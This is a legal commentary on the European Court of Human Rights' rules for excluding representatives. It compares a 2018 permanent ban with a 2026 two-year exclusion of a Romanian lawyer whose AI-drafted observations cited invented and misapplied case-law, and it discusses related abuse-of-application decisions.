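The new Rule 44D fully resolves Obreja's main objection for any later exclusion. It expressly allows a lawyer to be excluded from every case, even indefinitely, so the Court no longer has to stretch a rule about a single applicant. It also gives the decision to the President of the Court, whose authority extends beyond one Chamber's cases.

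The Rules now include a right to comment before exclusion or removal. In 2018 the Court chose to warn Tselovalnichenko, but neither Rule 36 § 4 (b) nor the old Rule 44D required it to. Removal also now always requires exceptional circumstances, whereas under the old Rule 44D a President of a Chamber could exclude representatives from a case merely for misleading or long-winded submissions.

The President must now give reasons for excluding a lawyer but need not publish them, so the press unit could still describe an exclusion as an internal decision, as it did in 2018. Even so, the Court's press release on the Romanian lawyer gave the public considerably more information than the 2018 release had.

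The amendments also partly addressed the Ukrainian bar's complaint, because a bar association can now comment before the decision instead of learning about it afterwards through its government. But they did not set a standard of proof or require the Court to wait for a national investigation, so a bar that objected to a "presumption of guilt" in 2018 could still do so.

In the Tselovalnichenko case, consulting the respondent government could have helped the Court check whether Ukrainian government offices had issued the letters, but Ukraine was also Tselovalnichenko's opponent. Obreja had warned that States might put pressure on lawyers whose cases affect their interests, though under the new rule a government can only comment.

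The Court did not adopt the judicial review that Obreja wanted. An excluded lawyer can now be restored, an option Tselovalnichenko did not have in 2018, but restoration is not an appeal. The amendments also left "exceptional circumstances" undefined and added no procedure for informing or protecting an excluded lawyer's clients.

It is unclear whether Tselovalnichenko could use the new procedure. Rule 44D § 3 provides for restoring people whom the President has excluded, but the Court barred her under the old Rule 36 § 4 (b). A strict reading would leave her permanently banned, with no right to ask for the ban to be lifted. It would be more sensible to let her apply, since the Court now gives that opportunity to anyone it excludes indefinitely.

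## How has the Court dealt with other misconduct by representatives?

When a representative misleads the Court, the Court usually dismisses the client's application as an abuse of the right of application. The client loses the case, but the representative can still act in others. The Court has warned since at least 2017 that it may also ban lawyers who systematically misuse its resources, but few such bans are known.

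### Two prisoners and the wrong dates

On 3 March 2026, in *Dmytro Mykolayovych Volozhanin against Ukraine and Ruslan Mykhaylovych Znakovan against Ukraine*, a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights dismissed two complaints about conditions in Ukrainian detention facilities because the applicants had given false dates. Each man had a professional lawyer, who signed the application form for him.

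Volozhanin's form stated that he had spent 11 months in the Kyiv pre-trial detention facility, from 11 February 2020 until his release on 6 January 2021. The Ukrainian government produced records showing that he had arrived there only on 4 October 2020, so he had stayed for about three months. Znakovan's form, dated 7 June 2021, stated that he was still in a prison in Vinnytsya, in cell no. 65. According to the records, he had left on 11 May.

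Both lawyers had asked the facilities for information before applying, and the replies may show how the errors began. The Kyiv facility's certificate gave the date of the court ruling that sent Volozhanin there, 11 February 2020, which a hasty reader could have mistaken for his arrival date. But his form also stated that he had spent 34 days in one cell, three months in a second and the rest in a third. The first two periods alone are longer than his real stay, so a misread certificate can't be the whole explanation. Znakovan's certificate correctly stated where he was on 29 April 2021, but his lawyer apparently did not check again before applying more than five weeks later.

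The government accused both applicants of deliberately misleading the Court. Neither lawyer offered an explanation. Volozhanin's lawyer sent a brief reply maintaining the complaint. Znakovan's lawyer sent observations that were largely identical to ones he had filed for other clients and that answered arguments the government had not made. However, he changed the dates to match the government's records.

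### When is a false statement an abuse?

Knowingly relying on false facts and deliberately withholding important information can both be an abuse. The Chamber considered false statements in an application form more serious than withheld information, and thought that a lower standard of proof arguably applied to them. It still used three tests from the cases on withheld information: whether the facts were untrue and related to the "very core of the case", whether the applicants had given a sufficient explanation, and whether they had acted intentionally.

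The Court had never defined the "very core of the case", so the Chamber drew a general definition from earlier decisions. A fact belongs to the core if it could decisively influence the Court's ruling on admissibility, the merits or compensation. The dates met this test because the length of a person's detention helps determine whether the conditions violated Article 3 of the Convention, which prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment, and also affects the award. Volozhanin would have received compensation for 11 months instead of three. Znakovan's compensation would have covered the whole period up to the Court's judgment, long after he had left.

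Under this definition, the same fact can be central to one case and unimportant in another. In *Streltov v. Moldova* (2010), the complaint was that the authorities had not complied with a national judgment, and the Court found it an abuse to hide that they had since complied in full. In *Vartic and Others v. Moldova* (2011), the complaint was about delay in complying, and the Court did not treat later compliance as part of the core, presumably because paying late does not undo the delay. It also matters when the undisclosed event happened. In *Bulea v. Romania* (2013), the Court found no abuse where an applicant failed to mention that he had left prison two months after applying, whereas Znakovan had already left when he applied.

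Applicants may make arguments that turn out to be wrong. If Volozhanin had called his cell overcrowded and the judges had disagreed, he would have lost that point without abusing the right of application. The Chamber did not extend the same tolerance to the dates the two men gave, because nothing suggested that either facility had held them without recording it.

On the second test, the Chamber noted "with regret" that the applicants had not addressed the false dates at all. An explanation can be decisive. The lawyers' silence also counted against their clients on the third test, which concerns intent.

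The judges gave two other main reasons for inferring intent. The first was that the applicants had professional lawyers. The Court expects better submissions from lawyers because of their professional duties and commercial interests, and it considers them less likely to make an innocent mistake, especially about something as simple as a date. The second was that both lawyers knew from experience that a longer stay in detention usually means a larger award. Volozhanin's lawyer had represented hundreds of applicants before the Court and Znakovan's had represented dozens, mainly in detention cases.

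The Chamber was also worried about the number of similar cases. Since January 2020 the Court had found violations in more than 800 applications arising from the same problem in Ukrainian detention, and it had registered more than 300 new applications since the start of 2025. The Court does not always ask the government for observations in such cases, and if nobody outside the Registry checks the dates, a false date can easily lead to an inflated award.

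This reasoning shows more convincingly that the lawyers were careless than that anyone meant to deceive the Court. A lawyer with hundreds of similar files has a financial motive to exaggerate, but also many opportunities to make mistakes. Znakovan's form listed more than two years and 11 months of detention, but the dates on it add up to slightly less than two years and ten months. This could be exaggeration or bad arithmetic. In its conclusion, the Chamber relied on the untrue facts, the lack of an explanation and the context, and did not state outright that either applicant had acted intentionally. A lawyer who files a false date and then ignores questions about it can therefore lose a client's case without direct proof that anyone lied.

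### Why a misquoted judgment is different

The Chamber mentioned *Çağil v. Türkiye*, decided on 21 January 2025, as an example of misleading information that the Court did not treat as part of the core of the case. Someone had misquoted a decision of the Constitutional Court.

By the same reasoning, a hallucinated citation of a Strasbourg judgment would rarely make an application abusive. The Court can look up its own judgments, so an invented one should not change the result once somebody has checked it. The Court has no comparable way to check when a prisoner changed cells, and has to rely on the prisoner and the State.

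*Çağil* does not protect every misquotation. An invented passage from a national judgment could be more serious. If an applicant complains that a national court refused to hear a witness, and the lawyer quotes a refusal that does not appear in the judgment, the whole complaint might depend on that quotation. The Court could then reasonably treat it as part of the core of the case.

Still, dismissing the application is a poor response to most false citations of case-law, because it would punish the applicant for something that probably had no bearing on whether the State had violated the Convention. Refusing the observations or excluding the lawyer deals with the problem more directly. In its press release on the Romanian lawyer, the European Court of Human Rights did not mention any finding that her clients had abused the right of application.

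### Why the client bears the loss

The Chamber in *Volozhanin* did not establish whether the false dates came from the applicants or from their lawyers. The Court normally assumes that a representative acts on the applicant's instructions, so the applicant bears the consequences of the representative's conduct. If an applicant has lost a case because of a lawyer's malpractice, the Court expects the applicant to seek damages in the national courts.

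The Court has applied this approach in other cases. In *Martins Alves v. Portugal* (2014), the applicant's side did not tell the Court that two separate applications came from the same national proceedings and that the applicants were married to each other, an omission that could have doubled the compensation. In *Y.T. v. Bulgaria* (2024), the applicant had complained that the authorities refused to recognise his gender reassignment, and nobody on his side told the Court that the authorities had since recognised it. The Court had already given judgment, but it reopened the case and rejected the application as an abuse.

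There are good reasons to hold applicants responsible. Otherwise, an applicant could win an award, paid from public money, through a false statement as long as the lawyer made it. The Court would also have to find out what lawyers and clients had told each other in private, which it has neither the time nor the means to do in thousands of cases.

But the approach can be harsh on applicants who depend entirely on their lawyers. The Court communicated with Volozhanin and Znakovan only through their lawyers, who received the government's accusation and failed to answer it. The decision does not show that either applicant knew about the accusation, yet the judges drew "strong unfavourable inferences" from the silence. They noted that nobody had alleged undue restrictions on contact between the men and their lawyers, but the men could have been free to contact their lawyers without knowing there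 was an accusation to answer.

Volozhanin may also have had a good complaint about the three months he actually spent in the Kyiv facility. The Chamber could have corrected the dates and examined that shorter period, but it dismissed the whole application. He could not realistically apply again, since he had left the facility five years earlier and the time limit had long passed. Suing his lawyer, who lived in Limoges, France, might also have been difficult.

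Dismissal is also a weak deterrent for a lawyer with hundreds of clients, who loses only one of many cases. The client may lose the only case they will ever bring. Exclusion puts more of the penalty on the lawyer.

The Court's preference for dismissal is understandable, because dismissal is much simpler than exclusion. The judges who find the abuse can reject the application in the same decision, while exclusion requires a separate proposal, comments and order.

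### Concealed payments and outdated forms

In *Stevančević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2017), a former army officer complained to the Court that he could not recover a flat in Sarajevo that he had bought in 1992. He applied through a lawyer in October 2009. Neither of them told the Court that the authorities had paid him about 21,500 euros for the flat in April 2007.

The applicant said that he first learned of the payment from the government's observations. The Court found it "highly improbable" that he had not noticed such a large sum in his account. It also criticised the lawyer because neither he nor his client seemed to have checked whether the money had arrived, even though the client had given the authorities his bank details so they could pay him. The lawyer may not have known about the payment, but he could have found out by asking his client to look at a bank statement. The Court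 rejected the application as an abuse.

In *Petrosyan and Others v. Ukraine* (2021), a Committee decision, the European Court of Human Rights found a shorter delay sufficient to reject a complaint. Three applicants said they were still in detention facilities that they had left between five days and just over a month before applying. Their lawyers accepted the correct dates but did not explain the errors. The Court rejected the entire complaint of the applicant whose form was five days out of date, although he had spent almost three years in the facility.

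The judges in *Petrosyan* held that the false information concerned the core of the applications, but did not explain why a few days mattered so much. The later reasoning in *Volozhanin* offers an explanation, which is that compensation keeps growing until the judgment if an applicant claims to be still in detention. Even so, losing a complaint covering three years because of a five-day error seems disproportionate unless the error was deliberate, and the Committee did not separately discuss whether it was.

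In *Pasquariello and Mazzitelli v. Italy* (2024), two applicants complained that Italy had not complied with seven national court decisions ordering the Ministry of Economy and Finance to pay legal fees directly to the lawyer. The applicants were therefore apparently lawyers seeking their own fees. The government showed that the State had complied with six of the decisions more than four months before the application. The applicants did not comment.

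The Committee considered the question of abuse on its own initiative and rejected the whole application, including the complaint about the seventh decision. If the applicants were the lawyers, this result is easier to defend than those in the Ukrainian cases, because the people who withheld the information were also the ones who lost the money, and no client suffered.

### Abusive and disrespectful conduct

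The Court can also reject an application because of how someone behaves towards it, without finding that they lied. In *Stevančević*, it repeated that it should not have to deal with "manifestly abusive conduct" by applicants or their representatives that creates needless work. Such conduct includes making a series of hopeless and quarrelsome complaints. The Chamber in the Romanian case similarly described the time spent on the lawyer's errors as incompatible with the Court's "real functions".

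The Court may continue to examine an application after an apology for misconduct. It did so in *Georgian Labour Party v. Georgia* (2007), where the chairperson of the applicant party apologised for his conduct and promised to treat the Court with due respect. He was not a lawyer acting for a client, so the case does not show how the Court would respond to an insulting representative. But the Chamber in *Volozhanin* cited it to show that behaviour throughout the proceedings can matter, which suggests that a lawyer who promptly admits a mistake may help the client.

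### When might the Court exclude the lawyer instead?

In *Stevančević*, the Court said that lawyers must inquire diligently into the details of a case, follow the rules of procedure meticulously and urge their clients to do the same. It warned that "willful or negligent misuse" of its resources could damage a lawyer's credibility and, if systematic, lead the Court to ban the lawyer from representing applicants. Frequent negligence could therefore be enough for a ban.

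The warning referred to the old Rule 36 § 4 (b), on removal from a single case, but the Court wrote of banning lawyers from representing "applicants", in the plural. Almost two years before the 2018 ban, it seems to have believed that the rule allowed more than removal from one case. The ban was therefore less improvised than it might appear, although a warning in an earlier decision could not change the rule's wording.

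The Court has since repeated the warning almost word for word in several decisions, including *Petrosyan*. The legal research site Lexploria lists 53 citations of *Stevančević*, though some may not concern the warning. A standard paragraph at the end of a decision probably has little effect on a lawyer who has read it many times and never seen the Court act on it.

In *Volozhanin* the Court described the standard slightly differently. It reserved the right to exclude a representative under Rule 44D for conduct that was "systematic or otherwise aggravated", citing as authority paragraph 66 of *Ferrara and Others v. Italy*, a decision of 16 May 2023 on 19 applications.

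The words "or otherwise aggravated" allow the Court to exclude someone who has not misbehaved systematically. A lawyer who forges one document might be excluded, and so might one who makes the same avoidable error in fifty cases, but the Chamber did not say what makes conduct aggravated or how many incidents make it systematic. Neither word appears in Rule 44D, so they are the Court's interpretation of when exclusion is appropriate.

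Znakovan's lawyer is a difficult example. He had also represented two of the three applicants in *Petrosyan*. He told the Court that Znakovan and both of those applicants were still in facilities that they had already left. But he lodged Znakovan's application in June 2021, six months before the Court decided *Petrosyan*, so he had not yet received the warning in that decision. It is unclear whether he had received it by the time he failed to explain Znakovan's dates.

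Three similar errors by a lawyer who had represented dozens of applicants could be a pattern of deception or the result of bad office procedures. The Chamber's 2026 decision does not mention *Petrosyan* or record any proposal to exclude that lawyer or Volozhanin's. The judges may have thought that the errors were too few, or that dismissing the applications was enough. The decision therefore gives some idea of the conduct the Court is prepared to deal with by dismissal alone, but not of the point at which it would exclude a lawyer.

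A general web search finds only one exclusion under Rule 44D between February 2022 and November 2026, that of the Romanian lawyer. The Court's press release did not describe her exclusion as the first. Removals from a single case are probably even harder to find, because the President of a Chamber can order them during the proceedings.

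## What did the Romanian lawyer do, and how was the two-year exclusion decided?

The lawyer was one of two representatives in an application before a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights. She filed observations for the applicants that she had drafted with AI tools, and the Chamber found numerous errors in them about the Court's case-law. Almost all the public information about the case comes from the Court's press release of 18 November 2026. The Court named neither the lawyer nor the case. The respondent State was probably Romania, since the Chamber consulted the Romanian Government and apparently no other.

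### Three kinds of error

In her observations, the lawyer cited some cases that do not exist and attributed invented paragraphs to real judgments and decisions. She also cited real case-law that was irrelevant to her point or "plainly contradicted" it.

*Bulea v. Romania* can illustrate different kinds of faulty citation. In that 2013 case, the Court found no abuse although a prisoner had not mentioned his release. A lawyer who cited "*Bulea v. Norway*" would be citing a case that does not exist. A lawyer who quoted paragraph 900 of the real judgment would be inventing the quotation, because the judgment has no such paragraph. A lawyer who cited the real judgment to argue that hiding a release is always an abuse would be relying on a case that contradicts the argument.

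An invented paragraph of a real judgment can be more persuasive than an invented case, because a judge who recognises the case name may trust the paragraph number after it. An invented case leaves the argument without support, but a real judgment that contradicts the argument may harm the client more, because the opposing government can use it.

Irrelevance is partly a matter of opinion. Lawyers often argue by analogy from cases with quite different facts, and judges can reject the analogy without thinking the lawyer incompetent. If irrelevant citations had been the only problem, the exclusion would have been much harder to justify.

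Veronika Fikfak, a professor of human rights law at University College London, warned in a May 2026 talk that a chatbot may present formal support for an outcome without showing the facts that explain the Court's decision. Someone who relies on the answer may misapply a real case. Her talk, published in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026), concerned a chatbot planned for the Court's own judges and staff, but a lawyer drafting observations faces the same risk.

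The European Court of Human Rights did not say how many errors there were or how long the observations were. The French press release described the observations as *remplies d'erreurs* ("full of errors"), which is somewhat stronger than the English "numerous errors". Neither version shows whether most of the citations were wrong.

### Her explanation and the Chamber's answer

The lawyer acknowledged using AI to draft the observations. She called the mistakes "inaccuracies" and "citation errors", and admitted that she had not sufficiently checked all the case-law she cited.

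The Chamber did not accept this description and found a pattern of "numerous, repeated, substantive errors" rather than isolated citation mistakes. If a lawyer gets one digit of an application number wrong, the judges can still find the judgment and consider the argument, but they cannot find a judgment that does not exist.

The Chamber also thought that her admission was an understatement and that she had not checked some of the references at all. It thought so partly because many of the errors were repetitive and "a cursory check of HUDOC" would have revealed them.

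This inference is strong for the invented cases, because someone who searches for a case and finds nothing will normally remove it. Citing it anyway would have been dishonest, and the Court did not report finding that she meant to mislead it.

The inference is weaker for the real cases she misused, because a lawyer can open a judgment, misread it and cite it in good faith. But the Chamber found a complete lack of checking only for "certain case-law references", so it did not have to show that she had checked nothing.

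The Court did not say whether the lawyer reported the mistakes herself or admitted using AI only after the judges had found them. The timing matters because a lawyer who discovers and reports her own mistakes is in a better position than one who concedes them once they have been found. The Court also did not say whether she apologised or offered a corrected version.

### How the decision was made

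After finding the errors, the Chamber began proceedings under Rule 44D. It invited the lawyer, the Romanian Government, the Romanian National Bar Association and the Iași Bar Association to comment on the proposed exclusion. The Iași bar did not respond, but the other three apparently did.

The Chamber then circulated the comments and invited replies, so the lawyer could answer anything the Government or the national bar had written about her.

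The Court did not disclose what anyone wrote. It would be especially useful to know whether the national bar supported the exclusion or objected to it, because that could suggest whether Romanian lawyers took the errors as seriously as the judges did or hold one another to a less strict standard.

The Iași bar is presumably the lawyer's own, although the Court did not say so or explain the bar's silence. The bar may have preferred not to take a position on a member it might later have to discipline, or it may have missed the deadline.

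The Chamber took the comments into account and sent the President of the Court, Mattias Guyomar, a reasoned proposal to exclude the lawyer for two years. He approved it on 13 November 2026. Guyomar is the judge elected in respect of France, so he would not have sat in the Chamber if the case was against Romania.

The Court's public summary covers only the Chamber's reasoning, and it is unclear whether the President added reasons of his own. The Court also gave no dates for the observations, the comments or the proposal, so it is impossible to tell how long the process took or how long the lawyer could continue to act in any other cases in the meantime.

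### A duty to check, not a ban on AI

The Chamber concluded that lawyers must act as reasonably competent professionals and, before the Court, show "a high level of professional prudence". It based this on Romania's Legal Profession Act (Law no. 51/1995), the profession's rules and the Court's case-law.

It is reasonable to expect particular care in Strasbourg because, as Fikfak pointed out in her talk, applicants turn to the Court as a last resort, its judgments are final, and they have influence in all 46 member States. She was arguing for caution in the Court's own use of AI, but the argument applies to pleadings too. A false citation in a final judgment could be difficult to correct, and national courts might repeat it.

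The Chamber concluded from this general duty that the lawyer should have "independently and carefully" checked all the AI-generated references and arguments against authoritative sources, such as HUDOC, before she filed them.

This is a demanding standard. It covers all the references, so checking a sample is not enough. It also covers arguments, so the lawyer has to confirm that each case exists and read enough of the judgment to see whether it supports the point. "Independently" presumably means that she could not just ask the same AI tool whether its citations were real.

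The Court criticised the lawyer for failing to verify the AI's results, not for using AI or for failing to tell the Court that she had. A lawyer who drafts observations with AI, reads every judgment cited and corrects the mistakes would meet the Chamber's standard. Copying invented cases from a trainee's draft would presumably breach it, since the underlying duty of competence applies whoever or whatever wrote the draft.

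This much checking is necessary even if errors are uncommon, though one objection is that it removes much of the benefit of using AI. According to Fikfak, AI research tools from the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinate between 17% and 33% of the time. Those figures come from tests of 2024 products, and newer tools may be much more accurate. But even if only 2% of citations were wrong and the errors were independent, a pleading with 50 citations would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one.

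Fikfak also explained why people who intend to check may not do it properly. Automation bias can lead them to follow a system's recommendations blindly or to dismiss good ones automatically. Some treat the tool as a "moral buffer" that reduces their own responsibility. Under the Chamber's approach, using the tool does not reduce the lawyer's responsibility for what she files.

### The harm to the Court

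The Chamber concluded that the lawyer's conduct had caused "prejudice to the administration of justice". The Court had spent considerable time verifying the observations, had to start proceedings under Rule 44D, and then had to correspond extensively with the others involved.

The time spent on verification is the most convincing part of this, because none of that work helped decide whether a State had violated the Convention.

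The other two burdens are weaker reasons for an exclusion because they came from the exclusion proceedings themselves. The Court has to open proceedings and write letters whenever a lawyer faces exclusion, however minor the misconduct. If those burdens counted heavily, starting the process would help to justify excluding the lawyer.

The Court described the harm as wasted time, which matters for a court with tens of thousands of pending applications. It did not report that the errors had misled the judges or damaged the applicants' case.

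The Chamber found that, "all things considered", the lawyer's conduct met the threshold of exceptional circumstances. It is not clear from the public summary how much weight the Chamber gave each factor. A lawyer who had cited two invented cases and immediately admitted it might have received a lighter response, but this decision does not show how much less serious the conduct would have had to be.

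### What happens to the lawyer and the applicants

The exclusion covers the lawyer's pending and future cases. The Court did not specify when the two years start, but if they run from the date of the decision, they will end in November 2028. She can ask for restoration before the exclusion ends.

The exclusion's practical effect depends on how many other cases she has in Strasbourg, which is not public. If she has none, two years may make little difference to her income, although her reputation could suffer more if her name became known. A lawyer who specialises in the Convention could lose much of her practice.

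The applicants in this case still have their other representative, so they do not have to find a new lawyer unfamiliar with the file. The Court did not say whether it had contacted any clients the lawyer has in other cases.

It is unclear what happened to the observations. The Chamber may have refused them, accepted a corrected version, or left them in the file and ignored the false citations. If they are still in the file, the remaining representative has good reason to correct them, because some of the arguments may be sound despite the false citations.

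The Court also did not explain why it excluded only one of the two representatives. It attributed the observations to the excluded lawyer, and her colleague may never have seen them. If the colleague had read and approved them, the same duty to check would arguably have applied to both.

### Reactions and the unpublished decision

According to the French press release, the Court served the reasoned decision on the lawyer. It also informed the applicants, the Government and both bars of the exclusion, but it is unclear from the release whether they received the full reasons. The decision does not appear to be public, so outsiders have only the Registry's summary.

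Which AI tool the lawyer used is also unknown. Relying on a general chatbot for case-law might seem more careless than using a product sold for legal research, but the Chamber's requirement that lawyers check the output would apply to either.

Press coverage has added little to the Court's announcement. Vremea Nouă, a regional newspaper in Vaslui, eastern Romania, drew on the announcement in *Avocat român, interzis la CEDO pentru doi ani* (2026), published the day after it appeared. The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес also summarised the announcement in *Вигадані ШІ рішення коштували адвокату права виступати в ЄСПЛ* (2026), but did not name the lawyer or report any response from her.

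News searches find no public reaction from the lawyer, the national bar or the Iași bar, and no report of disciplinary proceedings in Romania. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because the case has received little coverage and a bar could investigate privately.

The Court happened to host a meeting with the CCBE, which represents European bars, on 19 November, the day after it announced the exclusion. According to the Court's short account of the event, *Roundtable discussion* (2026), Guyomar spoke about the importance of lawyers and the Court's role in protecting them, including their freedom of expression and the confidentiality of their communications with clients. The account does not mention AI or the exclusion, although the participants may have discussed them.

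### Had the Court given lawyers guidance on AI?

The Court does not seem to have issued guidance on AI for representatives before it excluded the lawyer. It cited none in its press release, and the Chamber relied on general professional duties.

The Court had not told lawyers in advance how it expected them to check AI-generated drafts, which raises a question of fairness. The objection is weak for the invented cases, because a lawyer needs no guidance on AI to know that the judgments she cites must exist. Guidance would be more useful on less obvious questions, such as whether lawyers should disclose their use of AI or may upload a client's confidential documents to an outside service.

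Much public discussion of the Court had been about its own use of AI. In June 2025 a Council of Europe conference on the Convention system considered how the Court should use new technologies. In May 2026 a Council of Europe drafting group on new technologies and litigation trends at the Court held its first meeting, where Fikfak gave her talk.

At the same meeting, Klaudiusz Ryngielewicz of the Registry described a new platform for processing cases, parts of which will use AI tools the Registry is developing. He did not present it as a way to check pleadings. A fairly simple program could expose many invented cases by comparing the application numbers in observations with those in HUDOC.

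Laurent Pettiti, a Paris lawyer who heads the French bars' delegation in Brussels, warned the group about AI hallucinations. He argued that humans must systematically check every use of AI and that the lawyer alone remains responsible for the content and rigour of submissions to the Court. The Chamber applied a similar standard later that year, but Pettiti was speaking as a lawyer and could not set rules for the Court.

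As far as the press release shows, Pettiti went further than the Chamber in wanting lawyers to explain to clients how they might use AI in a case and to obtain informed consent where necessary. He linked this openness to lawyers' duty of loyalty to both the client and the Court. He also recommended regular training, good-practice guides and security checklists, and suggested that bars share some of the costs so that small firms are not at a disadvantage. The drafting group's parent committee is due to produce a report on new technologies at the Court by 2027.

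## How does the two-year exclusion compare in grounds and length?

The Romanian lawyer's two-year exclusion is much lighter than the permanent ban of 2018, and the Court imposed it for much less serious conduct. No other order barring a representative from all cases is known.

| | Ban of December 2018 | Exclusion of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule used | Old Rule 36 § 4 (b), written for removal from one case | Rule 44D §§ 1 and 2 |
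| Who decided | "The Court"; no judge or Chamber identified | President of the Court, on a Chamber's proposal |
| Conduct | Documents with signs of forgery; applications for people who had died | Invented cases, invented paragraphs and irrelevant case-law |
| Dishonest or careless | The Court called it fraudulent, but did not establish who forged the documents | Careless; the Court reported no finding of intent |
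| Cases with misconduct | "A number of" applications and "several others" | One |
| Clients affected | Nearly 200, according to Pravdoshukach | Unknown, apart from the applicants in that case |
| Who could comment beforehand | The lawyer, at least on some of the documents | The lawyer, the Romanian Government, the national bar and the Iași bar |
| Length | Permanent | Two years |
| Way back | None in the rules of the time | A request under Rule 44D § 3 |
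| Lawyer named | Yes | No |

The last row, on whether the Court named the lawyer, matters because publicity can hurt a lawyer more than losing access to a court in another country. The Court did not explain why it left out the Romanian lawyer's name. It may not have needed to publish it, since it can write to any other clients she has, whereas in 2018 some clients could not be reached by post.

According to the legal magazine Justinian, an Australian judge referred some solicitors to their regulator but declined to name them because they had been candid with him. On that approach, the Romanian lawyer would have had a weaker claim to anonymity, since the Chamber thought she had understated what she did.

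### Was the conduct serious enough?

A Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights reserved Rule 44D for conduct that is "systematic or otherwise aggravated" in *Volozhanin*, eight months before the exclusion. The press release on the Romanian lawyer does not use that phrase. The unpublished reasons may, but outsiders have to judge for themselves whether the lawyer's conduct met that standard.

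The conduct is hard to call systematic, because the word suggests a practice that runs through a lawyer's cases, and the Court reported errors in only one set of observations. The Chamber did find a pattern, but only within that document. If the Court had found similar errors in her other cases, if she has any, it would probably have mentioned them. One could argue that filing AI output unchecked is a way of working, and that a lawyer who does it once has probably done it before, but that is a guess about her other files.

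The exclusion therefore depends on the words "otherwise aggravated". The best argument for the exclusion is that she did not check some of the references at all. Unlike a lawyer who tries to get a judgment right but misreads it, she left the judges and the other side to find out whether the judgments she cited existed.

In a similar case in December 2025, a court in the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone, considered a defence that cited several authorities that did not exist or did not fit. According to Damien Charlotin's database of AI-related court decisions, the court held that the failure to verify them was reckless. That word may describe the Romanian lawyer's conduct better than "careless" if she knew that AI tools invent cases, and by 2026 it would have been difficult for a lawyer using them to claim she had never heard of the problem.

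The number of errors mainly supports the same point, because an honest but hurried check might miss one invented case, though almost certainly not a long series of them.

Her understated admission is a weaker ground. People who face a penalty tend to play down their mistakes, and if the Court punishes them for that, the next lawyer may admit nothing. It would be different if she had claimed to have made some checks while knowing she had made none, but the Court did not report finding that.

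A full admission can still make a large difference to the penalty. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell acknowledged that a bankruptcy motion contained invented and misquoted citations. It apologised and corrected them, and Charlotin's database lists no penalty.

### Does it matter that judges can check the law themselves?

The main argument against exclusion is that the errors concerned the Court's own case-law. Nobody reported a fraud, and the judges could check the case-law in their own database.

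But judges can rely on pleadings only if they don't have to check every line. If each set of observations has 50 citations and each citation takes five minutes to look up, checking one set takes a little over four hours. For the 11,587 applications that the Court communicated in 2025, that comes to about 48,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 30 people. The real figure would be lower, because many communicated cases are repetitive and have far fewer citations. The calculation leaves out the time that governments would spend on the same checks.

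The time the Court loses to unchecked citations is a good reason to treat them as more than bad drafting. But any long or confused pleading wastes the Court's time, so lost time alone doesn't show that one lawyer's bad pleading was exceptional. It has to be considered together with the lack of checks.

*Volozhanin* also provides some support for the standard of care. The judges expected applicants and their representatives to show "a high level of prudence and genuine cooperation", because the Court relies on them to help it handle so many cases. The Chamber in the Romanian case asked for a high level of "professional prudence", which is nearly the same expectation applied to legal references.

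The outcome of *Volozhanin* is harder to reconcile with the exclusion. The two lawyers in that case did not explain false dates, and the Court reported no move to exclude either of them. The Romanian lawyer's errors were easier to detect, and she at least partly admitted them, yet the Court excluded her for two years.

One explanation is that the Chamber in *Volozhanin* could dismiss the applications, which was probably not an option in the Romanian case. If the judges in the Romanian case wanted to penalise the lawyer, they had few options besides exclusion. Another explanation is that each Chamber decides for itself when to propose exclusion, and some may be more willing than others to do so.

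Rule 44D also doesn't require intent, whereas the Court must establish intent "with sufficient certainty" before it dismisses a case over withheld information. A lawyer's carelessness can therefore be enough for exclusion but not enough to end the client's case. This seems right, because the lawyer was the one who failed to check.

On balance, the reported facts can meet the "otherwise aggravated" part of the standard, mostly because the lawyer did not check some references at all. They meet it only narrowly, and a Chamber that took a stricter view of "exceptional circumstances" could reasonably have decided that one bad pleading called for a lesser measure.

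### Would a lighter measure have been enough?

The President of the Chamber could have refused the observations under Rule 36 § 4 (b). The appeal court in the US state of Oregon did something similar in *Williams v. Tracy Honl* in April 2026, when it struck out a lawyer's brief and ordered $8,044 in costs. According to Charlotin, the brief contained one invented case, one false quotation and three misrepresented cases, a mixture much like the one in the Romanian case.

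The Strasbourg Court would struggle to copy the costs order, since its Rules do not provide for fining representatives. It could refuse to reimburse the fees for useless observations, because it awards successful applicants only the costs they necessarily and reasonably incurred. But the client, rather than the lawyer, would bear that loss unless the lawyer waived the bill.

The President could instead have asked for a corrected version. Obreja, who criticised the 2018 ban, pointed out that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights can give parties more time to correct defective evidence. This is sensible for an illegible annex or a wrong date, but less attractive when the corrections would come from the person who failed to check the original, since the Registry would have to verify the whole document again. Asking the other representative to make the corrections would have reduced that problem.

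Removal from the case is the more credible alternative. It would have spared the Court much of the correspondence it later counted as part of the harm, and the applicants would still have had their second representative.

Removal and exclusion differ in kind, as the European Court of Human Rights has recognised when reviewing national measures. In *Angerjärv and Greinoman v. Estonia* (2022), two lawyers complained that national courts had removed them from ongoing proceedings. The Court held that the removals did not determine their right to practise their profession and did not affect them seriously enough to engage the right to private life.

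According to a summary on Lexploria, the Court based the distinction on how the measure affected the lawyers' right to practise. They had lost specific clients in specific proceedings, but had not faced a "general ban" on representing anyone before all or certain courts. An order under Rule 44D is a general ban before one court, so by the Court's own reasoning it is the more serious measure and should need a better justification.

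Exclusion has to be justified by the need to protect other cases. Removal from a single case makes sense where the problem is between a lawyer and a particular client or Chamber. The Romanian lawyer's failure was in how she prepared her work, so it could recur in any case she took. Exclusion protects her other clients and the other Chambers for two years, without each having to discover the problem for itself.

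If she has no other cases in Strasbourg and was unlikely to bring any, this protection matters little, and the exclusion works mostly as a warning to other lawyers. The Court could have given much the same warning by removing her from the case and issuing a press release. It did not say whether the Chamber had considered this.

### Is two years a long time?

A two-year exclusion is lighter than a permanent ban. It ends without a further decision, and the lawyer knows roughly when. The difference in conduct also supports a difference in length. A careless lawyer can learn to look up cases, and a colleague or bar association can help her. Knowing when to trust a lawyer again is much harder after a series of forged documents, even if the Court never established who forged them.

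However, a lawyer excluded for a fixed period may permanently lose clients with pending cases. Although applications can take years, a client's case may be over by the time the exclusion ends, or the client may have found another lawyer and see no reason to change back.

Two orders are too few to establish a scale of exclusion lengths. They differ in almost everything that could affect the length: the type of misconduct, the number of cases, the evidence of dishonesty and the rule the Court applied. Nobody can tell how much each factor contributed to the gap between a two-year and a permanent exclusion.

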